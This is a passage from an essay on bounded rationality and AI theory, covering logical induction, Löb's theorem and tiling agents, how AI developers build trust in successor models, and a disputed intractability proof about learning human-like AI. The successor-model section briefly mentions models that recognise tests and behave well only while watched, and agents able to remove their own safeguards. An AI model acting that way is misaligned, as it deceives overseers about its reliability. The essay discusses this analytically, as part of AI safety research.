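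This deals well with trivia, but number theorists cared a great deal about Fermat's last theorem. Dogramaci can reply that the theorem does not follow from the axioms by any simple step, and that nobody in 1990 was considering the intermediate lines of Wiles's proof. But someone trying to prove a theorem arguably ought to be interested in whatever lines lead to it, in which case the requirement applies to each line in turn. To avoid this, Dogramaci needs to limit what a person ought to consider, probably by appealing to the person's time and ability.

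### What a bookmaker can exploit

The Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey sketched in a 1926 essay and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1930s, is the best-known defence of the axioms. In this argument, a person's credence in a statement is her fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay $1.20 for the two tickets. Exactly one will pay out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Anyone whose credences break the axioms would likewise accept as fair some set of bets that is certain to lose her money.

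To exploit a bettor's credence in a mathematical statement, a bookmaker has to know whether the statement is true. In 1990, a person with a credence of 0.9 in Fermat's last theorem would have sold a ticket paying $1 if the theorem was true for 90 cents, and was bound to lose 10 cents, but no bookmaker could have known this. Eells observed that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the bettor lacks, so a bettor is safe from every possible bookmaker only if she is logically omniscient.

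Hacking suggested counting people as irrational only if a bookmaker of their own ability could exploit their bets. Eells replied that such a bookmaker would miss whatever the bettor missed, so anyone unaware of her own inconsistencies would again count as rational. That is a good objection if the bookmaker is a copy of the bettor. It is weaker if the bookmaker, though limited in computing time, can notice patterns that the bettor has overlooked, as the bookmakers in logical induction can.

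### Why "only the obvious consequences" fails

A natural compromise would require people to respect obvious consequences and no others. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a short proof that this cannot work for a person with a single set of credences. Take a chain of statements A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next. Respecting each step means that

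P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ).

So P(A₁) ≤ P(Aₙ), however many steps separate them. A long proof is such a chain, so anyone who respected every obvious step would also respect the unobvious implications.

Skipper and Bjerring respond by separating what a person believes from what she could come to believe by reasoning. They measure her ability by a number n, the most inference steps she can make. If B follows from A within n steps and her credence in A is 0.7, then she can reason her way to a credence of at least 0.7 in B. Until she does, her credences may be arbitrarily incoherent. This avoids the problem of chained inferences, because two inferences of n steps each can add up to one that is beyond her. Critics have pointed out that this account describes what people can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring doubt that a formal theory should prescribe which inferences people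 make, just as it should not prescribe which evidence they collect.

Dogramaci does state duties, but they apply to reasoning over time. Suppose a person is considering two statements and is in a position to know that the first cannot be true without the second. If her credence in the second is lower, she must raise it or lower her credence in the first, on the basis of that knowledge. He assumes that nobody is in a position to know a remote consequence such as Fermat's last theorem without a proof. This gives sensible verdicts about the mathematicians of 1993. However, much depends on the phrase "in a position to know", which he does not analyze.

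Elga and Rayo give up the assumption that a person has a single set of credences. In their example, Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but has accidentally left the answer on a note nearby. Standard theory cannot explain why Watson should look at the note, because it treats him as already certain of the answer. Elga and Rayo represent his state of mind as a table that gives different credences for different circumstances. For example, someone who can easily spell "dreamt" may still fail to think of it when a crossword asks for a word ending in MT, because that knowledge is available to her only when she is asked to spell the word.

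In this model, thinking makes more information available. Watson is offered a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence simplifies to "it is sunny and windy, but not both". At first he thinks it has a fair chance of being true. He then works through its parts, learning at each step how one "and", "or" or "not" behaves, until his credence falls to zero and he declines. Elga and Rayo treat thinking as one more option, which Watson should choose when its expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They acknowledge that this threatens a regress, since working out whether to think also takes thought.

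Elga and Rayo's simple model can still require too much. A poker player may know that the next card has a 4 in 52 chance of being an ace, a 13 in 52 chance of being a heart and a 1 in 52 chance of being both. The model requires her to immediately assign "ace or heart" a probability of exactly 16 in 52. Elga and Rayo credit this example to Dogramaci, and expect a realistic account of what is obvious to humans to be too messy for a concise formula. Logicians who study knowledge face much the same choice. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task as balancing idealization against agents' logical abilities, and extends it to what agents count as ignorant of.

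### Ignorance or lack of access?

In the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz questions whether everyday evidence shows that people lack logically omniscient credences. "Credence" is a theoretical term, and we observe only that people say they don't know the 12th digit of π, complain about wrong change after miscounting it, and make bad chess moves. Some of these cases may reflect uncertainty about words. A man walking around in a T-shirt might say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, although he knows it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature.

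Other cases are harder to explain away, such as a chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves. The player already knew how every piece could move, and would learn no new facts from an explanation of the mistake. Schwarz sees this as a failure to access information the player already has. He therefore finds little help in theories that let people believe in "impossible worlds", descriptions that break the laws of logic. It is hard to say what a world in which the losing move was safe would be like. Theories of fragmented belief seem to him more promising but still crude. People can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

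If Schwarz is right, the premise that humans lack logical omniscience needs to be stated more carefully. But an ideal agent is supposed to choose the best action given everything that follows from its information, and the chess player does not, even if she has information that she cannot use. The human example therefore still counts against requiring logical omniscience, as long as the requirement concerns what an agent can act on. Schwarz's point matters more for anyone hoping to copy human reasoning, who would need to know how people store and retrieve information as well as what rules their credences follow.

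### Logical induction

Garrabrant and his co-authors at MIRI approached the problem through an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner prices every share, and the price is its credence in that sentence. If a share in "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" costs 10 cents, the reasoner's credence is 10%.

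A slow process that proves theorems runs alongside the market. By day n, it might have proved every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Its list of theorems grows every day and eventually rules out everything that contradicts the axioms.

The traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. On day n, a trader receives all prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It must work out its strategy in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Its orders must also change smoothly as prices change. This matters for sentences such as "my price today is below 50 cents", which traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise. Because its orders change smoothly, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.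 MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the work, adds that prices for such sentences end up extremely close to 50 cents, and that no efficient method can tell on which side.

To value a trader's holdings on day n, one considers every assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked $50 by then and is sure to make 50 cents on every share it buys later. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process has proved "A or B", they are worth at least $10,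 even if both A and B remain undecided.

A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that a program can produce such prices. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Each day, the program combines more traders from a list into one large trader and sets prices that leave this combined trader nothing to exploit. The impossibility result of Mercier and his co-authors doesn't apply because the prices on any given day may break the probability axioms, which they have to satisfy only in the limit.

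### What follows, and what doesn't

Many results follow from the absence of exploitation, usually because a trader could profit if the result were false. For example, every price must eventually settle. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The settled prices obey the probability axioms and give every theorem a probability of 1.

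A logical inductor can also assign accurate probabilities to sentences before they are proved. For example, a program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists and each run takes far longer than the last. The sentence "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down for any n, but checking it may take until long after day n. A logical inductor still learns the pattern, and from some day onwards it gives the nth sentence a probability close to 1 by day n. Garrabrant and his co-authors compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

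If no efficient method can predict the digits of π at some sequence of very distant positions, a logical inductor comes to give each digit about a 10% chance of being a 7. Its probabilities are also calibrated in the long run. Among the sentences to which it gives about 80%, the proportion that are true approaches 80%, provided that this proportion settles. It may not settle if the sentences come in ever larger blocks that are true or false together. A reasoner who sensibly gives each sentence 50% will then look badly wrong after a billion true ones in a row. Logical inductors also learn to trust their own future beliefs.

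Almost all of these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor eventually learns each pattern, but the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes. The criterion also allows absurd prices for the first billion days, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a limited time. An engineer therefore can't use it to tell whether today's credence in a particular claim is reasonable. Garrabrant and his co-authors acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and is impractical. The algorithm also has no way of deciding which questions deserve its attention, whereas Watson did this within seconds.

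*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to choices. Roughly, a rational agent in this theory keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about which actions bring rewards, and acts on those whose predicted rewards it actually receives. This fills part of the gap, but the agent again learns over an endless series of decisions, so the theory gives little guidance to someone who faces a choice only once.

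### Choosing between norms

Mathematicians who gave sensible odds on Fermat's last theorem showed that good reasoning without omniscience is possible. This justified looking for a theory of it, but their example does not determine what the theory should require. Garrabrant and his co-authors collected seventeen properties proposed for a good reasoner and showed that no reasoner can have them all. One of these, which the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, is that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general law, with no exceptions, should approach certainty that the law holds. No computable method can do this for every such law in arithmetic and also have beliefs that are consistent in the limit, so logical induction gives up Gaifman's property. Human practice offers little guidance on whether to require it, since computers have checked the Collatz conjecture beyond 10²¹ and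 mathematicians still want a proof.

The traders could also be given different limits. Garrabrant and his colleagues limited them to polynomial time partly because it is mathematically convenient. Stricter limits would give a reasoner that runs faster but misses more patterns. People can tolerate many gaps in their reasoning because those who might exploit these gaps are mostly other people with similar limits. An AI that deals with much faster machines would have to withstand stronger traders, and may need to come closer to logical omniscience than any human does.

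## Proof of one's own reliability: trusting oneself and one's successors

An AI might build one of those faster machines itself, or rewrite its own program to become one. It would first have to judge whether the new machine would reason reliably and keep pursuing the same goal. MIRI researchers studied a strict form of this requirement, in which the AI must prove that it can rely on whatever its successor proves. People never prove this about themselves, or about the students and colleagues who take over their work.

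Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used the term "tiling agent" for an agent that would approve a successor much like itself, because its design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. They found that an agent relying on proof has trouble tiling because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

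If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. Suppose φ is the Collatz conjecture. A mathematician who accepts the axioms of arithmetic will agree that if those axioms imply the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But T cannot prove this conditional unless it can prove the conjecture.

The proof uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", written L ↔ (□L → φ). Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

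1. If T proves L, it also proves □L, since checking a proof is a mere calculation. Together, L and □L imply φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □φ.
2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □L → φ.
3. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T then proves □L, and with step 2 it proves φ.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* covers Löb's theorem alongside Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent, sufficiently strong theory can prove its own consistency. Gödel's result follows from applying Löb's theorem to a falsehood such as 0 = 1. If such a theory T could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, it could also prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because a conditional with a false first half is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1.

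### Why the chain of successors ends

Suppose agent A1 has a goal G and takes an action only after proving in T that the action leads to G. It considers building A0, a faster agent with the same goal, the same axioms and the same rule. A1 can read A0's program and prove that A0 will take an action b only if T proves "b leads to G". But A1 needs to know that b actually leads to G. To get from one to the other, it needs

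□(b leads to G) → (b leads to G)

for whatever action A0 may choose. By Löb's theorem, A1 can have this only for actions that T already proves will lead to G. A1 could try to work out everything A0 will ever do and prove each action safe, but an agent that A1 can predict so completely is hardly an improvement on A1. So A1 refuses to build A0, even though A0 would be exactly as reliable as A1 is. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, note that the obstacle blocks "even obviously safe rewrites".

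A1 can approve a successor that uses a weaker logic. Let T+1 be T with added axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same axioms about T+1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+5 can approve one that reasons in T+4, which can approve one in T+3, and so on down to T. The agent in T has none of these axioms, so it cannot approve another like itself. Each generation can also prove less mathematics than the one before. For example, T+5 proves that T+4 is consistent, which T+4 does not prove. Starting with a stronger system only delays the end of the sequence, because even in the infinite towers of these systems that logicians can define, any descending path stops after finitely many steps.

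Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways around the obstacle. One uses an infinite series of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each Tₙ has an axiom that guarantees the next system's conclusions if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Arithmetic can prove this condition for any particular n but not for all n at once, and this gap keeps the construction consistent. However, an agent that reasons this way concludes that standard set theory is inconsistent.

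Looser rules can fail in the opposite direction, as Fallenstein and Soares showed with the procrastination paradox. In the paradox, an agent must press a button at some point but may wait as long as it has proved that a later version will ensure that the button gets pressed. Each day it proves that tomorrow's version will either press the button or leave it to a version that will, so it waits, and no version ever presses the button.

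### Why anyone would want proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not think this difficulty would block AI. They expected that a machine could use any way around it that humans have, since humans run on ordinary physics. They wanted a simple model of self-modification in which something definite goes wrong, so that researchers could start working out what a better account would need.

They were also interested in proof for a practical reason. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced their paper, the worry is that each self-modification might add its own independent chance of catastrophe. If that chance is p, the probability of getting through N changes unharmed is (1 − p)^N. The aim, according to the post, is not a feeling of absolute safety.

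| Chance of catastrophe per change | Safe after 10 changes | Safe after 1,000 changes | Safe after a billion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 99.9% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 billion | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 99% |

To keep the total risk to 1% over a billion changes, an agent must keep the risk of each change to about 1 in 100 billion. Ordinary testing could not establish so low a rate. With proofs, the risk does not add up in this way, because they all depend on the same axioms. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false and no other source of error, the total risk stays at 1% however many changes the agent makes. The proof checker also has to work, and it may not, as the 2026 bug in Lean's kernel showed. But a bug in the checker is also a single fault shared by all the proofs,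 and engineers can look for it in one small piece of code.

### The objection from human self-trust

In 2016, Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's work mainly through detailed reviews of individual papers. One paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about getting proof software to reason about its own proofs. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) quotes the reviewers and answers them. One reviewer accepted that there was a real gap in the theory and room for disagreement about it, but doubted that it would matter in practice. The reviewer thought the difficulty would probably not arise for an agent that reasons with probabilities and judges its own reliability by the same kinds of evidence people use.

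An accountant who has found mistakes in 1 of her last 200 tax returns will expect about a 1 in 200 chance of a mistake in the next one, and will check it more carefully if she did it after a sleepless night. She doesn't need the principle that whatever she concludes is true, and she would be foolish to adopt it.

Soares agreed with most of the review. He wrote that one justification for the reviewer's intuition was that "humans manage to more-or-less trust themselves most of the time", and that MIRI wanted to turn such intuitions into theory. Logical induction, which MIRI was about to publish, was partly an attempt to do that. He thought he and the reviewer still disagreed mostly about how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

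Another reviewer expected real agents to rely on heuristics and to use logic only where it helps. Soares replied that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. This warning is fair, since self-reference can cause trouble outside formal logic. But he assumes that the heuristics approximate proof, and the accountant's habits don't seem to approximate a proof that she is always right.

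Human self-trust shows that reliable reasoning does not require a proof of one's own soundness, but it does not explain how self-trust works. A comment on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a 2013 LessWrong post, makes this point in response to people who ask why a problem matters if humans already solve it. The commenter is apparently Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked with MIRI on probability and self-reference, since the commenter calls that work "my result". He argues that if some natural theory captures how people reason about their own decisions, researchers still have something interesting to find.

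### Christiano on stable self-improvement

Christiano was nevertheless unconvinced that AI safety depended on finding it. In his blog post *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as people do. The value of building a successor is one such quantity. If the agent does not systematically guess too high or too low, it will give the successor the right weight without any special principle of trust.

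Christiano's account of human self-trust is much like the accountant's. People have no axiom about their own soundness, and they trust themselves as far as experience supports it. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgements like those of wise peers, as strong evidence that new considerations can overturn. For example, someone might assign 49% to the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50%". When she learns that she did, she has evidence that the sentence is true, so she raises her estimate. A paradox of this kind is not a serious threat to a reasoner who can revise her trust in her own judgements.

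He also questioned the number of changes. Ten successive improvements of 30% multiply an AI's productivity almost fourteenfold (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8), by which point the AI is far beyond its designers' original work. Developers can batch small changes, and he estimated that waiting for a 30% gain before deploying each batch would slow progress by less than a quarter. He therefore thought it was misleading to talk of billions of changes, and that "tens" would be more accurate even in an extreme case. With ten changes, a risk of 1 in 1,000 on each gives a total risk of about 1%.

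If he is right, even the logical obstacle is much less serious. An agent that started in T+100 could approve a hundred generations of successors before the chain ended. An Open Philanthropy reviewer proposed a similar finite supply of self-trust. Soares granted that it helps in a sense, but said that nobody planned to run such agents and that MIRI was studying the obstacle as a symptom of a deeper gap in the theory of reasoning.

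Christiano was most concerned about self-concealing errors, where a new version works almost exactly as intended but has subtly different aims. He thought these errors were much easier to avoid than bugs in general, because earlier versions could watch later ones and one unforeseen situation was unlikely to defeat several supervising systems at once. This is plausible for software that people write and can read, but less reassuring for a trained neural network, because nobody writes down its aims and a change in them may leave no visible trace.

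### A series of changes that no human has made

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on machine learning and program verification, also appealed to the human example. He argued that people predict their own future behaviour well enough and that software tools routinely prove facts about programs, and he questioned why an AI should run into Löb's theorem. Benja Fallenstein (the same researcher, under another spelling) answered with a thought experiment in the comments on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. In it, engineers make a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a simulation of his brain detailed enough to think as he does. The emulation then makes billions of mostly small changes to itself, trying to become superintelligent without losing its values.

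Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. The emulation might rely on careful human reasoning and end up broken or with very different values. Or it might work out how much confidence each change required, find that ordinary reasoning could not supply it, and stop well short of a billion changes. The only way Fallenstein knew of to reach the necessary confidence for most of the changes was formally verified proof. But Fallenstein said that a convincing case that ordinary reasoning could make self-modification safe would make the Löbian obstacle seem less important.

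The same argument came up under the post that announced the tiling paper. One commenter wrote that people are not an existence proof here because they do not make billions of successive changes to themselves. Another wrote that human intelligence proves a mind can reach the human level without such a series, and asked why an AI would need one. Both are right, since the human case shows that intelligence does not require billions of self-modifications but provides no evidence that human-style judgement would survive them.

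Humans also have little experience of redesigning their own minds. People learn all the time, but learning leaves most of the brain's basic machinery as it was, and they can often undo a bad habit. Evolution made the longest series of changes to that machinery, and it preserved nobody's goals. When people hand a project to successors, such as the later trustees of a charity, the aims often drift within a few generations. So humans are a good counterexample to the claim that a reasoner must prove its own reliability before it can act sensibly, but a poor one to the claim that it needs such a proof to keep a goal fixed through a long, unsupervised series of redesigns. Whether anyone should build a machine that has to keep its goal fixed in this way is still an open question, and if Christiano is right about the numbers, nobody needs to.

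### Probability in place of proof

The reviewer's hunch about probabilistic reasoners has some mathematical support. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Suppose a reasoner is almost certain that 0 = 1 is false, and knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can then prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 90%. It can therefore prove "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem applied to high probability as it applies to proof, the reasoner would now have to prove 0 = 1, but it has no reason to. The system T cannot make the same argument about proof, because it cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1.

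Armstrong's argument removes an obstacle but does not establish that a probabilistic agent would leave its own design alone. Demski and his co-authors try to show when it would. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face.

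Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on what the agent outwardly does. A robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to solder and then behave as the rewired robot would have. In a fair world both policies do equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in advance in a single calculation and no version of it has to rely on another's judgement.

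An agent that makes its choices one at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and on the second it cannot remember the first. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It therefore presses red, though it would have gained by rewriting itself beforehand to press green both times.

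Demski and his co-authors prove, under stronger assumptions, that self-modification is never strictly better for agents of this second kind. The agent must know its own decision rule, and its separate choices must not fail to coordinate, as in the button example. Each self-modification may change only one of the agent's responses and may not trigger others. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew which option was best. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they admit the assumption is rather strong. They describe their results as mathematical sketches that are still far from offering practical advice.

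These theorems give conditions under which an agent has no motive to change itself, which is useful to know about an agent that could remove its own safeguards. But the model assumes that every self-modification works as intended, so it leaves out the small errors that compound in the table above. Demski and colleagues also expect that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a modification was if it changes the agent permanently, in endlessly many situations, because the agent never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences. The accountant's method has the same limit, since her track record is good evidence about the next tax return but much weaker evidence about a change to how she does every return from now on.

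### When models help to build their successors

AI developers in 2026 do not wait for proofs of this kind. Language models help write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors, but each new model comes out of a training process, and nobody can state its goals precisely enough to prove that they match its predecessor's. Developers rely on evidence more like the kind Christiano described, much as an employer does when learning to trust a new employee. Developers test a new model's behaviour before release, have people and other models monitor its work, restrict what it can access, and keep older versions to fall back on.

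So far, the number of generations also fits Christiano's estimate better than Fallenstein's. A company trains a modest number of major models, and people decide at each stage whether to continue. Christiano's confidence in several layers of supervision is less convincing. If the supervisors are models with similar training, a situation that misleads one may mislead them all. A model that can recognise a test may also behave well only while it is being watched, in which case many more tests of the same kind would add little evidence that it is reliable.

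Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have much the same reasons as people to fear a more capable successor, and would probably avoid creating one. Salib allows for exceptions, such as an AI that fails to recognise the danger or one that has solved the alignment problem. An AI that held back for this reason would be following the more cautious of the two courses Fallenstein foresaw for the emulation. At present, though, companies decide when to train the next model, and a model's reluctance would matter only if they heeded it or the model could act on it.

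## A claimed proof that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned from data

New AI models are trained on examples, most of them written by people. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no such process can produce a human-like mind with a realistic amount of time and data. They offer a mathematical proof, the Ingenia theorem, named after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build such a mind this way. The theorem is about how hard it is to find a human-like program, not whether one could exist, so it isn't answered by the obvious retort that human minds exist. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2023) makes that point about existence in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, where he writes that machines that think like humans must be possible "because they have been overrunning the landscape for millenia".

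### Dr. Ingenia's task

Ingenia can observe people in as many situations as needed. Each observation pairs a situation s, a string of n bits, with something a person did in that situation. From these pairs, Ingenia must produce a program A, at most K bits long, that behaves somewhat like a person.

The standard is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a person might show in situation s. If B has 1,000 members and B_s has 10, a random choice is human-like 1% of the time. Ingenia's program has to do slightly better than that:

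Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Ingenia needs to find such a program only with some small probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If d is 2 and situations are 100 bits long, the program only has to beat chance by 1 in 10,000, and Ingenia only has to find one in 1 of 10,000 attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They give Ingenia advantages that real engineers lack. Ingenia may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data contain no errors or bias, and a program that meets the standard is certain to exist. The researchers reason that the problem real engineers face must be at least as hard as this one.

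A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, and intractable otherwise. For an input of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰. The proof establishes that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The theorem depends on the assumption that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, even one that makes random choices. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

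### How the proof works

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. The solver can draw samples that pair an n-bit string x with a single bit y. The solver also receives a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

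If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, a program in the chance case can beat a coin flip by at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The solver only has to decide which case holds, and this is intractable even though the two cases are almost as far apart as they could be.

Now suppose that someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour in it, and set K equal to k.
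2. Run the learning method many times, getting a program each time.
3. Test every program on fresh samples and keep the best.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it does not.

In the perfect case a good program exists, so enough runs will very probably find one. In the chance case no program of the permitted length can pass the test. Every step is fast, so the whole procedure would quickly solve an intractable problem. Therefore, no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

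Encryption is a more familiar example of a program that is easy to run but hard to find. A modern cipher is a short program that encrypts a message in microseconds. As far as anyone knows, a person without the secret key could study its inputs and outputs for a lifetime without learning to predict the next output better than chance.

### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of a mind such as language or reasoning. They argue that because developers have limited time, they must either use a fast method or stop a slow one early, and neither solves the learning problem. They call the resulting systems "decoys", which may look human-like but will prove wrong in exponentially many situations under rigorous testing. They also argue that building a mind one capacity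 at a time would not help, because quickly building the parts and quickly joining them would be a fast solution to the whole problem, which they claim to have proved impossible.

The paper is also directed at companies that call artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable. According to van Rooij and colleagues, anyone who says this must prove that they have a tractable procedure for finding it. That is a fair demand if someone claims AGI is literally inevitable, but too strong if they merely expect it, since people often have good reason to expect a method to work without proof that it will.

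### What human brains show

The existence of human brains does not refute the theorem, because its authors already grant that human cognition is a form of computation and that some algorithm therefore produces human behaviour. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" to argue that such an algorithm may still be infeasible to learn from data. They point out that their result holds even if the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

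Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, separates several claims that are easy to confuse. Sceptics may hold that human-level language is uncomputable, that computing it takes too long, or that it can be computed quickly but no language model could learn it from a feasible amount of data. If brains are physical computers, an ordinary conversation is a counterexample to the first two claims. It doesn't refute the third, because it shows that human-level language can be computed quickly but not how a system could acquire that ability. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments are about learning.

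### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, had already objected to the Ingenia theorem in 2024, in a critique later published in the same journal as the original paper. In the proof, the learning method receives samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may follow any distribution, including the most difficult ones. The proof therefore rules out a method that succeeds on every distribution, but Ingenia needs one that succeeds only on the distribution of human behaviour, which is highly structured. Nothing in the formal statement of AI-by-Learning describes human behaviour, so the proof would work just as well if "human" were replaced with "pigeon". According to Guerzhoy, the proof really establishes that some functions are easy to sample from but cannot be learned by such systems.

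This also undermines the inference from Ingenia's problem to the real one. Ingenia's problem is easier than the one engineers face because its data are perfect, but much harder because the method must succeed on every distribution. A problem can be NP-hard in general and still be manageable in the cases that matter. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be true is NP-hard, but chip designers routinely use software that does it for formulas with millions of variables, because formulas that describe real circuits are seldom the hardest ones.

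If the argument were sound, it would also rule out image recognition. ImageNet's best-known benchmark consists of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. If each photograph is treated as a situation and its label as the human behaviour, the same proof would imply that no feasible method can learn to label photographs noticeably better than chance. But in 2012 a neural network had the right label among its top five guesses for about 85% of the test photographs, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues cite that network as an example of how large a program can be.

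The network succeeded partly because of its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Its design assumed that a useful visual feature, such as an edge, can appear anywhere in a picture. The right bias can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose each situation consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, so that there are about a million possible situations, and the correct response to each situation is yes or no. If any combination of responses is possible, a learner that has seen half of them knows nothing about the other half. If the response depends on only two of the facts, there are at most 3,040 possible rules. About 110 random examples are then enough for a learner to be 95% sure of having a rule that is right at least 90% of the time.

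To repair the proof, someone would need to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that this particular distribution is hard to learn, and to account for the biases of actual learning systems. Showing that some part of human behaviour is hard to predict would not be enough. For example, people can encrypt messages by hand, and no feasible learner could predict the results without the key. But other people could not predict them either, so failing at this would not make a machine less human-like.

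Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human behaviour, although it does not prove that human behaviour is learnable. In 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the conclusion for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without answering the objection. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. In a footnote they allow that AI systems may predict or imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and they limit the theorem to domain-general performance, meaning coping with whatever comes up. This narrows the claim, but the proof is no more about domain-general human behaviour than about any other kind.

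### Evolution as a search

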